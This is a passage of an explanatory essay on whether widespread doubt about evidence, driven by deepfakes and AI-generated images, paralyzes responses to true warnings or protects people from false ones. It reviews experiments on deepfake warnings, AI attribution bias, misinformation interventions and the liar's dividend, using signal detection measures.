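# Does widespread distrust of evidence paralyze collective action or protect people from false alarms?

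## The question and the terms it depends on

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person or event. Realistic synthetic media are now cheap and common, and many people have started to doubt genuine recordings. A Penn State news-literacy podcast described an Australian high school teacher who showed a class two short videos, one real and one AI-generated, and asked which was which. A third of the students confidently called the fake one real, and another third thought the real one was AI-generated. This was only one class and two clips, but the students made both of the relevant errors, believing a fake and doubting a genuine recording.

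The *paralysis hypothesis* is that general distrust of evidence makes people and institutions fail to act, or act too late, on true warnings. The *protection hypothesis* is that this distrust keeps them from acting on false or manipulated warnings. Both can hold for the same person because they concern different warnings. For example, a resident who ignores every flood video on her phone will ignore both the real one and the fabricated one. The useful questions are therefore how much of each effect occurs, and whether some kinds of doubt protect people without paralyzing them.

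Most studies on this question measure what people believe, some record what people say they would do, and few observe what people did about a real warning. A finding about belief may not apply to behavior.

### Where the worry came from

Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), set out much of the current worry in *Deep Fakes*, which described harms in both directions. They argued that a convincing fake could set off a public panic, and pointed to two precedents that didn't involve deepfakes. In early 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile. Earlier, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, had staged two hoaxes, about a chemical disaster in Louisiana and Ebola spreading in Atlanta. Chesney and Citron thought these stories did limited harm because they lacked evidence and people could easily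 check the facts. Fake audio of the head of the Centers for Disease Control calling for a cover-up would have supplied the missing evidence.

The same article also contains the opposite worry, that newsrooms unable to authenticate footage quickly may hesitate to report real, disturbing events. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by falsely calling real evidence fake. They relied on legal analysis and imagined scenarios and did not measure how audiences behave.

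Others worried more about the doubt than about the fakes. Ovadya (2018), in *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, asked which would hurt civilization more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". That same year a writer named Schwartz, quoted in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), feared that people "will come to regard everything as deception". A policy adviser who took part in *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a study of expert opinion, had a similar fear and saw less danger in any specific lie than in people ceasing to believe that truth is possible.

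These are forecasts, and experiments by Schiff and colleagues give them little support so far. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they tested what happens when a politician falsely dismisses a real scandal as fake. Such claims generally did not lower trust in the media. A brief exposure in a survey cannot rule out a gradual loss of trust over years, but the results are evidence against the idea that a single false claim of fakery makes people disbelieve everything.

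### Four states that people call distrust

Suppose a clip of smoke over the local refinery is going around a town.

One woman cannot tell whether a clip was filmed today or three years ago, so she looks out of the window to check. Her uncertainty is about a single item, and it ends when she learns more. Skilled people have this kind of uncertainty too. Gizmodo's *2025 Was the Year I Couldn’t Believe My Eyes* describes someone practiced at spotting fakes who called at least one real video fake that year.

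Her neighbor has fallen for two AI videos this month and has decided that everything on his phone is fake. He dismisses both the clip and the fire department's own post. This is *general distrust*, a lower belief in all evidence, whether true or false. Some well-meant advice encourages this. An expert in Macquarie University's *Too good to be true* suggests that people should now assume by default that social media posts are AI-generated. That assumption does no harm when the post is a pet video, but it might when the post shows smoke over a refinery.

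A third resident no longer believes anonymous clips but has signed up for the county's text alerts and reads them. This is *selective distrust*, which means believing unreliable evidence less while believing reliable evidence as much as before or more. Ovadya wanted people to achieve this, to "trust the trustworthy and disregard the disingenuous".

The commuter scrolls past the clip of the smoke without wondering whether it is real, because wondering has never helped him. Ovadya calls this *reality apathy*. Metro US's *The man who predicted the fake news crisis says something much worse* summarizes his view that people who discover they cannot tell real from fake "just give up". The commuter has no opinion about whether the clip is real, while the man with general distrust firmly believes it is fake.

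Writers have since used the term more broadly. CNAS's *Digital Threats to Democracy* (2020), a commentary from a Washington think tank, defines reality apathy as the perception that making a positive difference in the world is too hard. It attributes this perception as much to a flood of bad news as to false news, and reports that experts expect weaker political mobilization and lower voter turnout. This definition is closer to helplessness. Someone in that condition may believe a warning completely and still not act on it, so a survey of belief would not detect the problem. It seems clearer to keep "reality apathy" for giving up on finding out what is true and to use "helplessness" for giving up on having any effect.

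### Measuring doubt with signal detection

Telling general from selective distrust takes numbers, and psychologists have a standard tool for it. Signal detection theory grew out of research on how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. Apply it to warnings, some true and some false, which a person either accepts or rejects. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Person accepts the warning | Person rejects the warning |
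|---|---|---|
| Warning is true | Hit | Miss |
| Warning is false | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In everyday speech, a false alarm is a false warning, whether or not anyone heeds it. The narrower *false-alarm rate* in signal detection is the share of false items that a person accepts. The paralysis hypothesis predicts more misses, and the protection hypothesis predicts more correct rejections.

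Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, applied this scheme to news. Every item leaves a reader with some impression of how true it seems. True items seem truer on average, but the impressions overlap, so some fakes look more convincing than some real stories. *Discernment* is the distance between the two overlapping bell curves. The *response threshold* is the point on the scale at which the reader starts to say "real". The usual formulas are:

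d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Fifty percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about +1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means a person accepts true and false items at the same rate and so cannot tell them apart. Someone who accepts 99 percent of the true items and 1 percent of the false ones scores 4.65. Proportions of exactly 0 or 100 percent give infinite values, so researchers adjust them slightly toward 50 percent before calculating. The threshold measure c is 0 when misses and false alarms are equally common, positive for a skeptical person and negative for a credulous one.

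In one extreme case that Batailler and colleagues work out, a person accepts 1 percent of everything, true or false, which gives a c of +2.33 and a d′ of zero. This person would score 99 percent on a test that contained only fakes.

So a fall in belief in fakes doesn't show whether discernment has changed unless someone also measures belief in true items. Suppose a publicity campaign about deepfakes cuts the share of fakes that people believe from 16 percent to 2.3 percent. At least three things could have happened.

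| | True items believed | Fakes believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| After: selective distrust | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| After: general distrust, same discernment | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After: general distrust, worse discernment | 30% | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A study that showed people only fakes would report the same success in all three cases. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* makes this complaint about research on training people to spot misinformation, arguing that measuring only how well people spot it cannot show whether they have also begun to reject accurate information.

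The row for general distrust with unchanged discernment also shows both hypotheses coming true together. Out of 100 true and 100 false warnings, misses rise from 16 to 50, while the number of false warnings accepted falls from 16 to about 2. Nobody became any better or worse at telling true from false. One threshold moved, and it moved for both kinds of warning. (Note that c rises under selective distrust as well, so a high c is not enough to diagnose general distrust. The hit rate has to fall.)

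A study needs to include true items, but how it scores the answers also matters. Many researchers subtract the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones and call the gap discernment. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* shows that this gap also depends on where people set their thresholds. So does the gap between the percentages of true and false items that people believe. If a credulous group believes 97.7 percent of true items and 50 percent of fakes, the gap is about 48 points. If its members become warier and believe 84 percent and 16 percent, the gap grows to 68 points. This looks like a gain in skill, but d′ is 2.0 in both cases. The paper recommends instead plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds and measuring the area under the curve, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment.

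The meaning of c's sign also depends on what a study treats as the thing to detect. In some studies that is the fake, so a "hit" is a fake correctly spotted. A positive c in those studies means reluctance to call things fake, which is the reverse of its meaning here.

*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates discernment and the overall threshold from a further factor, "myside bias", the habit of accepting claims that fit one's own views and rejecting claims that do not. In effect, people keep a lower threshold for claims they agree with. *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, the John Templeton Foundation's account of related work by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, reports that people are quite good at telling true from false, and that when bias misleads them, it more often makes them reject something true than accept something false.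 If people judge warnings the same way, extra suspicion would add to the kind of error that bias already produces most. This gives the paralysis hypothesis some support, but only at the level of belief, and judging whether a claim is true is very different from deciding whether to leave home.

Discernment and threshold also vary separately outside the laboratory. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers, 2026) measured each of them for claims about Russia's war against Ukraine, using a 2022 survey of 19,037 people in 19 European and American countries. People who relied on newspapers showed better discernment for both pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements. Social media use was not associated with discernment but was associated with more balanced evaluations, and people who got their news through messaging apps showed both lower discernment and stronger bias. These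 are correlations about belief, so they cannot show that newspapers improve judgment. They do show that asking whether a population has become "more distrustful" combines two separate quantities.

### From an event to joint action

Signal detection describes one person judging one item. A joint response to a real event usually involves five steps, and doubt can enter at each: a signal, verification, an official warning, public belief and coordinated action.

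The signal is the first trace of the event, such as a sensor reading or a worker's phone video of a leak. Doubt can stop it before anyone checks it. The worker may never send the video because they expect people to call it a fake, or a duty officer may delete it as another hoax.

Synthetic media add most obviously to the burden of verification. Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line*, which draws on a workshop of journalists, technologists, policymakers and academics, notes that content is easy and cheap to produce while checking it is slow and expensive, and that audiences now do much of the judging. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that the burden also shifts to institutions such as journalism, courts, elections and finance. Doubt can do damage even when checkers reach the right answer, because they may reach it too late to be useful. The paralysis hypothesis therefore covers acting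 too late as well as not acting.

Next, an agency has to decide whether the evidence meets its own threshold for issuing an official warning. Officials may wait for more evidence because they doubt the footage, or because they trust it but expect the public to dismiss a warning. Once the warning is out, public belief depends on the four states described above and on whether people think the agency sent the message, which they may wonder about even if they accept that the agency is honest.

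The last step can fail even if everyone believes the evidence. Some responses, such as an orderly evacuation, work only when many people take part, and a resident who is convinced may hold back because she expects her neighbors to doubt it.

Small amounts of doubt compound along this chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps independently lets through 90 percent of true warnings and 30 percent of false ones. Then 59 percent of true warnings lead to joint action, compared with about a quarter of one percent of false ones. If doubt rises slightly at every step, so that each lets through 80 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones, the share of true warnings that lead to joint action drops to 33 percent. The added doubt stops few additional false warnings, because almost none led to joint action before.

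False warnings rarely have to pass through all five steps, though. A viral deepfake can go straight from signal to public belief without any newsroom or agency handling it, leaving only the public's own doubt to stop it. This suggests that the protection hypothesis will hold best where warnings reach people unchecked, and the paralysis hypothesis where people doubt warnings that have already passed several checks.

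## Whether synthetic media makes people doubt real evidence

The paralysis hypothesis holds only if synthetic media makes people doubt genuine evidence as well as fakes. Experiments since 2020 show that people call many real photos and videos fake, and that warnings about deepfakes make them do so more often. It is less clear how much of this doubt exists before a researcher asks about it. Almost all of the evidence is about belief, and the only behavior measured in the main experiments was signing up for a newsletter.

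### Early experiments with deepfakes

The first experiments tested whether deepfakes deceive people and mostly found that they make people uncertain. In 2020 researchers showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two of the versions left out the ending, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult. Only 16 percent said yes, while a third said they did not know. "Don't know" answers were more common after the two versions without the ending (35 and 37 percent) than after the full video (27.5 percent).

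People who answered "don't know" also trusted news on social media less. But the researchers estimated that the deceptive cuts, by creating this uncertainty, lowered trust by about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. No participant watched a genuine video, so the experiment could not show whether the doubt spreads to real evidence.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested that directly with two online experiments in the United States. In the first, half of the 1,396 participants watched a real recording of an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. The other half watched a deepfake version of it. Some people in each half also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

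Participants later rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, but a warning that helped people spot fakes would have raised the rating more for the deepfake.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect "a woman's right to choose". All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the clip should have surprised them. The share who agreed that it was a deepfake rose from 24.2 percent without a warning to 34.6 percent with one. The warning also lowered the share who accepted the fact that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, by 14.1 percentage points. This drop matters more for the paralysis hypothesis than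 the rise in suspicion, because someone can suspect a clip and still accept what it shows.

It is unclear how far this effect carries over to everyday life. The notice appeared directly above the clip and opened with "WARNING" in capitals. It did not say the clip was fake, but a reasonable viewer could take it as a hint that it was. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people usually learn about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see a doubtful video, and the study did not measure how quickly the effect fades. They also worried that politicians could use such warnings to dismiss real recordings.

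### Real photos that people call AI-generated

Newer experiments find that people often doubt real media even without a warning. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 participants judged political images drawn from a pool of forty that had circulated on social media. Half the images in the pool were AI-generated and half were real photos, with equal numbers favoring Democrats and Republicans. Participants correctly identified 81.81 percent of the AI images but only 64.14 percent of the real photos. Overall, they called 58.83 percent of the images AI-generated, when the correct share was 50 percent. The paper calls this systematic tendency to suspect AI manipulation the *AI attribution bias*.

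The percentages are enough for a rough signal detection analysis. Take "AI-generated" as the signal. The hit rate is then 0.818, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real photos that people called AI-generated, which is 1 − 0.641 = 0.359. The z-values are 0.908 and −0.362, so:

d′ = 0.908 − (−0.362) ≈ 1.27

c = −[0.908 + (−0.362)] / 2 ≈ −0.27

A d′ of 1.27 means that these people had real, if moderate, skill. The negative c means that they were quick to say "AI". With the same skill and a neutral threshold, they would have been right about 74 percent of both kinds of image. Their suspicion therefore gained them about 8 points on the AI images and cost them about 10 points on the real ones. Total accuracy hardly changed. (These values pool everybody's answers, and an average of individual scores could come out somewhat differently.)

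That exchange looks roughly even only because half of the images were AI-generated. Suppose 10 of every 100 political images in a woman's feed are AI-generated, and she judges them as the participants did. She will correctly flag about 8 of the 10, but also about 32 of the 90 real photos, so four out of five images she calls AI-generated will be real. She would probably be less suspicious if she knew how rare the fakes were, but news coverage of deepfakes seldom includes that information.

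Participants also often misclassified real images that conflicted with their partisan views, which looks like the myside bias that Gawronski and colleagues describe for news claims. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking were better at identifying both real and synthetic images. Knowledge of generative AI was mainly associated with better detection of synthetic images, so it seems to help people reject fakes more than it helps them accept real photos, though this is a correlation.

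Several other studies find the opposite bias, a tendency to accept material as authentic. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites earlier research that found this tendency. In *When Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Hemon-Hildgen and Kam (2026) tested 130 people, who could detect AI images with visible flaws. With highly realistic images, their sensitivity (d′) fell to about zero, and they leaned strongly toward assuming that a human had made the picture. Viewers in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) also believed too much, correctly judging 95.24 percent of a set of genuine "look-alike" clips but only 23.15 percent of deepfakes of familiar people.

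The results may differ because people recalibrate as image generators improve, a possibility raised in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. That may be part of the explanation, but two of the contrary results are from 2026. The subject matter seems at least as likely to matter, since a partisan image from social media gives people a reason to suspect manipulation that an ordinary portrait does not. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that varied the subject while holding the generator constant.

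Overall accuracy does not show whether synthetic media makes people doubt real evidence. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) gave 165 people difficult examples and measured an average accuracy of 54 percent. A tendency to call real images fake could produce that score, and so could a tendency to call fake images real.

### A news photo and a newsletter

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, used conditions closer to ordinary reading. They gave 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California, published by The Conversation, an outlet that publishes academics. They randomly assigned each person to see the original press-agency photo or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line stating its source. Participants then chose whether to receive the outlet's weekly newsletter, and only afterward answered whether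 the image had been AI-generated.

| Image with the article | Said it was AI-generated | Chose the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photo, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photo, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labeled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

When the images had no credit or label, people called the real photo AI-generated slightly more often than they did the AI image, but the 1.4-point difference is too small to mean much. As a group, they could not tell the two apart (d′ is about zero).

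The 47.2 percent figure is equally consistent with half of readers distrusting real photos and with most readers having no idea whether the photo was real. Readers answered from memory and could choose only "yes" or "no", not "unsure". If they had all guessed at random, about 50 percent would have said that the photo was AI-generated. The figure also doesn't show an AI attribution bias, since a little under half said "AI" for each of the two unlabeled images.

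The newsletter choice is a behavior, although a minor one. Participants thought they would receive a link and learned at the end that no newsletter would come. Neither the AI image nor the label changed sign-ups significantly. The study was large enough to rule out average effects bigger than about 5.5 to 7.8 points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Despite that null result, people who thought the image was AI-generated chose the newsletter about 10 points less often than people who thought it was real, and they rated the outlet as less accurate and trustworthy. Both differences held even when the photo was authentic. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behavior. If so, a reputable news source would already be losing part of its audience because people mistakenly doubt a real photo.

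The gap doesn't establish that, because the experiment randomized images and labels but not people's beliefs. A reader who is suspicious of online news in general may decline the newsletter and also say that the photo is AI-generated, without either one causing the other. The choice could also have influenced the belief, since participants were asked about the image after choosing, and someone who had just turned the outlet down might judge its photo more harshly. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found a similar pattern with art. People tend to credit works they like to humans, and their ratings and judgments of the source are related whichever question comes first.

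Adena and colleagues also split the sample by whether people identified the image correctly. Compared with the real photo, the AI image raised sign-ups by about 10 points among people who got it wrong and lowered them by about the same amount among people who got it right. Both differences reflect the same gap between people who believed their image was real and people who did not, so they are not further evidence. People who misidentified the AI image thought it was real, while people who misidentified the real photo thought it was AI-generated.

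A better test, an instrumental-variable estimate, uses only the differences in belief that the random labels caused. The labels shifted the share of people who said the image was AI-generated by about 10 percentage points. In this estimate, believing that the image was AI-generated lowered ratings of the outlet. The estimated effect on sign-ups was also negative but too imprecise to support a conclusion. The ratings result assumes that labels affect opinions of the outlet only through beliefs about the image, but a few participants thought the label meant that the article was AI-written too.

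These results don't rule out that believing an image is AI-generated affects behavior. If that belief cut a person's chance of signing up by 10 percentage points, a label that changed the share of people who held it by 10 points would change total sign-ups by only one point, which this experiment could not have detected.

### Doubt that carries over to the next item

For general distrust to develop, doubt has to spread from fakes to unrelated real items. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, using short videos and 100 participants. One group first watched videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while a control group watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The group that had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic and less confidence in its own judgments.

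Because of the disclosure, the participants' doubt was not a reaction to having been fooled. Seeing how realistic the fakes had become was apparently enough to cause it. But the sample is small, the doubt is self-reported, and the second set contained only genuine videos. The experiment therefore shows that people doubted real videos more, but not whether they would also have become better at rejecting fake ones.

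*Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* uses "spill-over" in a different sense, to mean the damage an AI image may do to the credibility of the message and the organization that posted it. Its two experiments showed 890 German speakers posts from fictional charities with real photos, labeled AI images, or unlabeled AI images. Labels helped people recognize the AI images but also lowered the credibility of the message and its source among people far from the political center.

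In that case the damage came from something true about the post. The result shows what a charity risks by using AI images, but it is not evidence that people start to doubt real photos from other sources. Reactions did not depend on how much an image appeared to document an event, which is a little surprising, since one might expect people to mind more when a synthetic image serves as proof.

### Warnings and fact-checks that lower belief in everything

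The methods fact-checkers and teachers use to make people more careful can have the same side effect as a deepfake warning. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested six such methods on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw simulated social media posts and then rated the accuracy of several true and several false claims.

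Each method had a standard version and one that the researchers had redesigned in the hope of avoiding side effects. The standard fact-check stressed who had made a false claim, and the redesigned one stressed the claim itself. The standard media literacy tips were about spotting fake news, and the redesigned tips were about spotting bias. The standard news item covered misinformation without context, while the redesigned one explained that research has found misinformation to have limited reach and effects.

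The table gives the American results, as changes in rated accuracy compared with a control group.

| What people saw | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | −0.10 |
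| News about misinformation, without context | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| News about misinformation, with context | −0.27 | −0.13 |

The interventions also lowered belief in true claims, but the size of this side effect relative to the drop in belief in false claims varied a lot. The fact-check that named a culprit cut belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones. News about misinformation without context cut both by nearly the same amount, so its effect was close to general distrust. The tips for spotting bias did worst, lowering belief in true claims with no significant effect on false ones.

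Only the two fact-checks improved discernment. Hoes and colleagues measured discernment as the difference between average ratings, which also changes when people's thresholds change. Results in Poland were broadly similar to the American ones. In Hong Kong, none of the methods had a statistically significant effect.

When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, all of the effects had disappeared, including the useful ones. This counts against the idea that one warning leaves people permanently distrustful. But people outside experiments hear such warnings repeatedly, and we can't infer the effect of repetition from a single exposure.

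Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested the effects of teaching people about generative AI. In November 2023 they assigned 897 Canadian adults to one of three groups. The first watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. The second watched a video on using the same tools to make art, such as a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with images, four genuine and four AI-made and false, and answered whether each event had ever occurred.

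People who watched the disinformation video had 1.16 times the control group's odds of rating an item fake. Someone who would otherwise call half of the items fake would call about 54 percent fake after watching it. The effect did not differ detectably between genuine and false items. Participants were barely better than chance at telling the two apart (an average d′ of 0.15), and the videos did not improve their performance.

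This looks like a small shift in threshold, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Tulin and colleagues calculated c for each person and found averages of −0.07 in the control group and −0.22 in the disinformation group (negative values mean a lean toward "fake"). The differences among the three groups were not significant. The significant result comes from a regression on about 7,000 ratings, which treats them as independent even though each person supplied eight, so the estimate looks more precise than it is.

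The art video's effect did not differ significantly from that of no video or from that of the disinformation video, so it is unclear whether people react to the threat or just to learning what the tools can do. Most people who had seen the disinformation video wrote in their comments that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore".

Education about synthetic media can probably do better than the videos and the deepfake warnings, which told people that convincing fakes exist without teaching them how to recognize one. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training helped analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones, the skill that selective distrust requires. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes a study in which written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot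 political deepfakes. That result is encouraging, but people could also spot more fakes because they had become more distrustful in general.

Adena and colleagues point to evidence that reminders of AI fakes can increase engagement with news, from a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung.

### Whether the question creates the suspicion

Most of these experiments may be flawed because they ask people whether something is fake. Tulin and colleagues draw on truth-default theory, which holds that people normally accept what they see and hear without considering whether it is true. In everyday conversation, they spontaneously question it less than 10 percent of the time. Suspicion needs a trigger, and a request to judge accuracy may be enough. Someone who would have scrolled past a real photo without doubting it may start looking for odd fingers when a researcher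 asks whether it is AI-generated.

In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, people called 36 percent of real photos AI-generated, but asking them to judge the photos may itself have raised that figure. Asking cannot explain the effect that Ternovski and colleagues found, because they compared a warned group with an unwarned group and both answered the same question. The question might even have hidden part of the effect by making the unwarned group suspicious. The experiments are therefore better evidence that warnings increase doubt than of how much doubt people ordinarily have.

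Researchers have tried to reduce this prompting. Ternovski and colleagues first asked whether the politician believed what he was saying, and left the explicit question about deepfakes until the end. Adena and colleagues put their question after the newsletter choice, but they had already asked participants about their familiarity with AI and use of language models, and more than half later guessed that the study was about AI. Their newsletter results therefore still involve some prompting, though less than most.

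People question whether media is real without being prompted. After Trump shared a video in January 2021 in which he conceded the election, some of his supporters suggested that the genuine recording was a deepfake. *Artificial authenticity* (2026), published by Bond, the British network of international aid organizations, describes a University of East Anglia study of 171 AI-generated images used by 17 major organizations. Fewer than one in five of the more than 400 public comments engaged with the humanitarian cause. The rest debated whether the images were real or criticized their technical quality.

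Those comments show that people can suspect an image is AI-generated without a researcher suggesting it. They also suggest that an argument about the picture can replace any discussion of the emergency, a harm that surveys of belief would miss. But the images were AI-generated, so the suspicious commenters were right, and people who comment are unlikely to be typical of those who see a post.

A separate problem is that people can think an image is AI-generated without thinking that what it shows is false. In *It Works When It Works*, AI labels made people think humans had been less involved in creating political images, whether or not AI had made them, but did not change how true people thought the images were. A reader could therefore call a real flood photo AI-generated and still believe that the town is flooding, and only the belief about the flooding matters for a warning. Tulin and colleagues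 asked about that kind of belief directly, and the Romney experiment measured something close to it. The 1,800-person study and the 47.2 percent figure from Adena and colleagues concern only where the image came from.

None of these experiments gave people a true warning and recorded whether they acted on it. The participants faced no danger, lost nothing by being wrong, and mostly could not check by looking out of the window, as the woman near the refinery did. With real stakes, people might check more carefully before dismissing a warning, or they might be more inclined to doubt it when doubt is convenient.

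Ternovski and colleagues recount one case in which mistaken doubt had consequences. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high school cheerleaders thrown off their squad by making a deepfake of them vaping. Video forensics experts then found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". Doubt did not paralyze the officer, who acted on his mistaken belief that a real video was fake.

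## Denying real evidence by calling it fake

People doubt real recordings without encouragement, but someone shown in a recording sometimes has a reason to encourage that doubt. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. They argue that because people know convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can plausibly call it fake, and that people who accept the denial, or merely become unsure, stop holding that person to account. They conclude that liars gain more as the public learns more about deepfakes.

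Most of the experiments concern political scandals, and none of those described below involves a hazard. A company could likewise dismiss a resident's video of smoke over its refinery as fake, but applying the results to that case takes some guesswork.

### How plausible a denial should be

Good evidence supports the first premise. *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024) cites an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 85 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about misleading deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues found that 22 percent of participants in February 2021 had not heard of deepfakes, compared with 8 percent in November 2022, although they recruited the two samples from different platforms.

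Knowing that fakes exist doesn't make every denial plausible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats plausibility as a probability, the chance that an observer should give to a genuine recording's being fake. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, supplies the number. Consider a recording that has passed a deepfake detector but carries no cryptographic signature from the camera that made it. One way to write the calculation is:

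deniability = f·m / [f·m + (1 − f)·p·u]

In this formula, f is the share of recordings people believe to be fake, m is the share of fakes the detector misses, p is the share of genuine recordings it passes, and u is the share of genuine recordings without a signature. The formula assumes nobody can forge a signature.

Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of fakes and passes 95 percent of genuine recordings, and no cameras sign their recordings. If people think that 5 percent of recordings are fake, deniability is about 1 percent. If they think 30 percent are fake, it rises to about 8 percent, even if the true share hasn't changed. If 80 percent of genuine recordings then came with signatures, deniability for unsigned recordings would rise to 31 percent, because a missing signature would look suspicious.

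The formula leaves out the denial itself, which a careful observer should treat as only slight evidence of innocence. An innocent politician would call the recording fake, and so would many guilty ones, though some would confess. If denials change opinions much more than this, it is probably because they remind people of fakes or give them an excuse to believe what they prefer. Chesney and Citron expected the second effect to matter.

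### What politicians gain

Schiff and colleagues tested the second and third premises in the five experiments mentioned earlier. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four still held or sought office. Some participants then saw a response that was attributed to the politician but written by the researchers.

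Some of these responses used a strategy that Schiff and colleagues call *informational uncertainty*, which plays on how hard it is to know what is true. The researchers based this category on statements like one by Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, who responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Other responses used *oppositional rallying*, which blames the politician's enemies and asks supporters to unite. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, did this when he accused his opponents of releasing "phony" tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed the recordings were real.

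Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how each strategy changed a combined score, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing. It covers the two experiments that used both text and video.

| | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant change | No significant change |
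| Oppositional rallying | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant change | +0.14 |

A single short denial had a fairly large effect when the scandal was reported in text. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44 percent of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw either kind of denial, the share was between 32 and 34 percent. These figures measure stated intentions, which participants never had to act on.

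The evidence that the denials changed people's beliefs about what had happened is weaker. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The last one used a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 percent to about 36 percent. Some participants may therefore have forgiven the politician without changing their minds about the facts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly suggests that the dividend does harm mainly by giving people license to disbelieve genuine evidence. But partisan excuse-making cannot be the whole explanation, because oppositional rallying raised support among members of the other party too, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 in the politician's own.

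The liar's dividend may also owe less to deepfakes and fake news than its name suggests. One experiment compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the flat denial by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Politicians could always say "I didn't do it", and Schiff and colleagues accept that liars today may gain no more than liars did in the past. They add that flat denials may work better now that people are less sure what to believe, but the experiment could not test this.

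Falsely calling real evidence fake did not lower trust in the media compared with staying silent, but it left trust 0.12 standard deviations lower than apologizing did. Flat denials produced almost the same gap. Schiff and colleagues think the apology may have raised trust, since it confirms that journalists got the story right.

### Denying a video

Denials mostly failed against video, the case that most worried Chesney and Citron. The one success came in an experiment in November 2022. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* suggests that such denials might become more effective as people grow more aware of deepfakes. That experiment also took place just after an election, when appeals to party loyalty may have been unusually persuasive. Wording may partly explain why the results differed between text and video. To dismiss a video, the politician had to claim that somebody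 had made a deepfake, but to dismiss a written report they only had to say that it was untrue.

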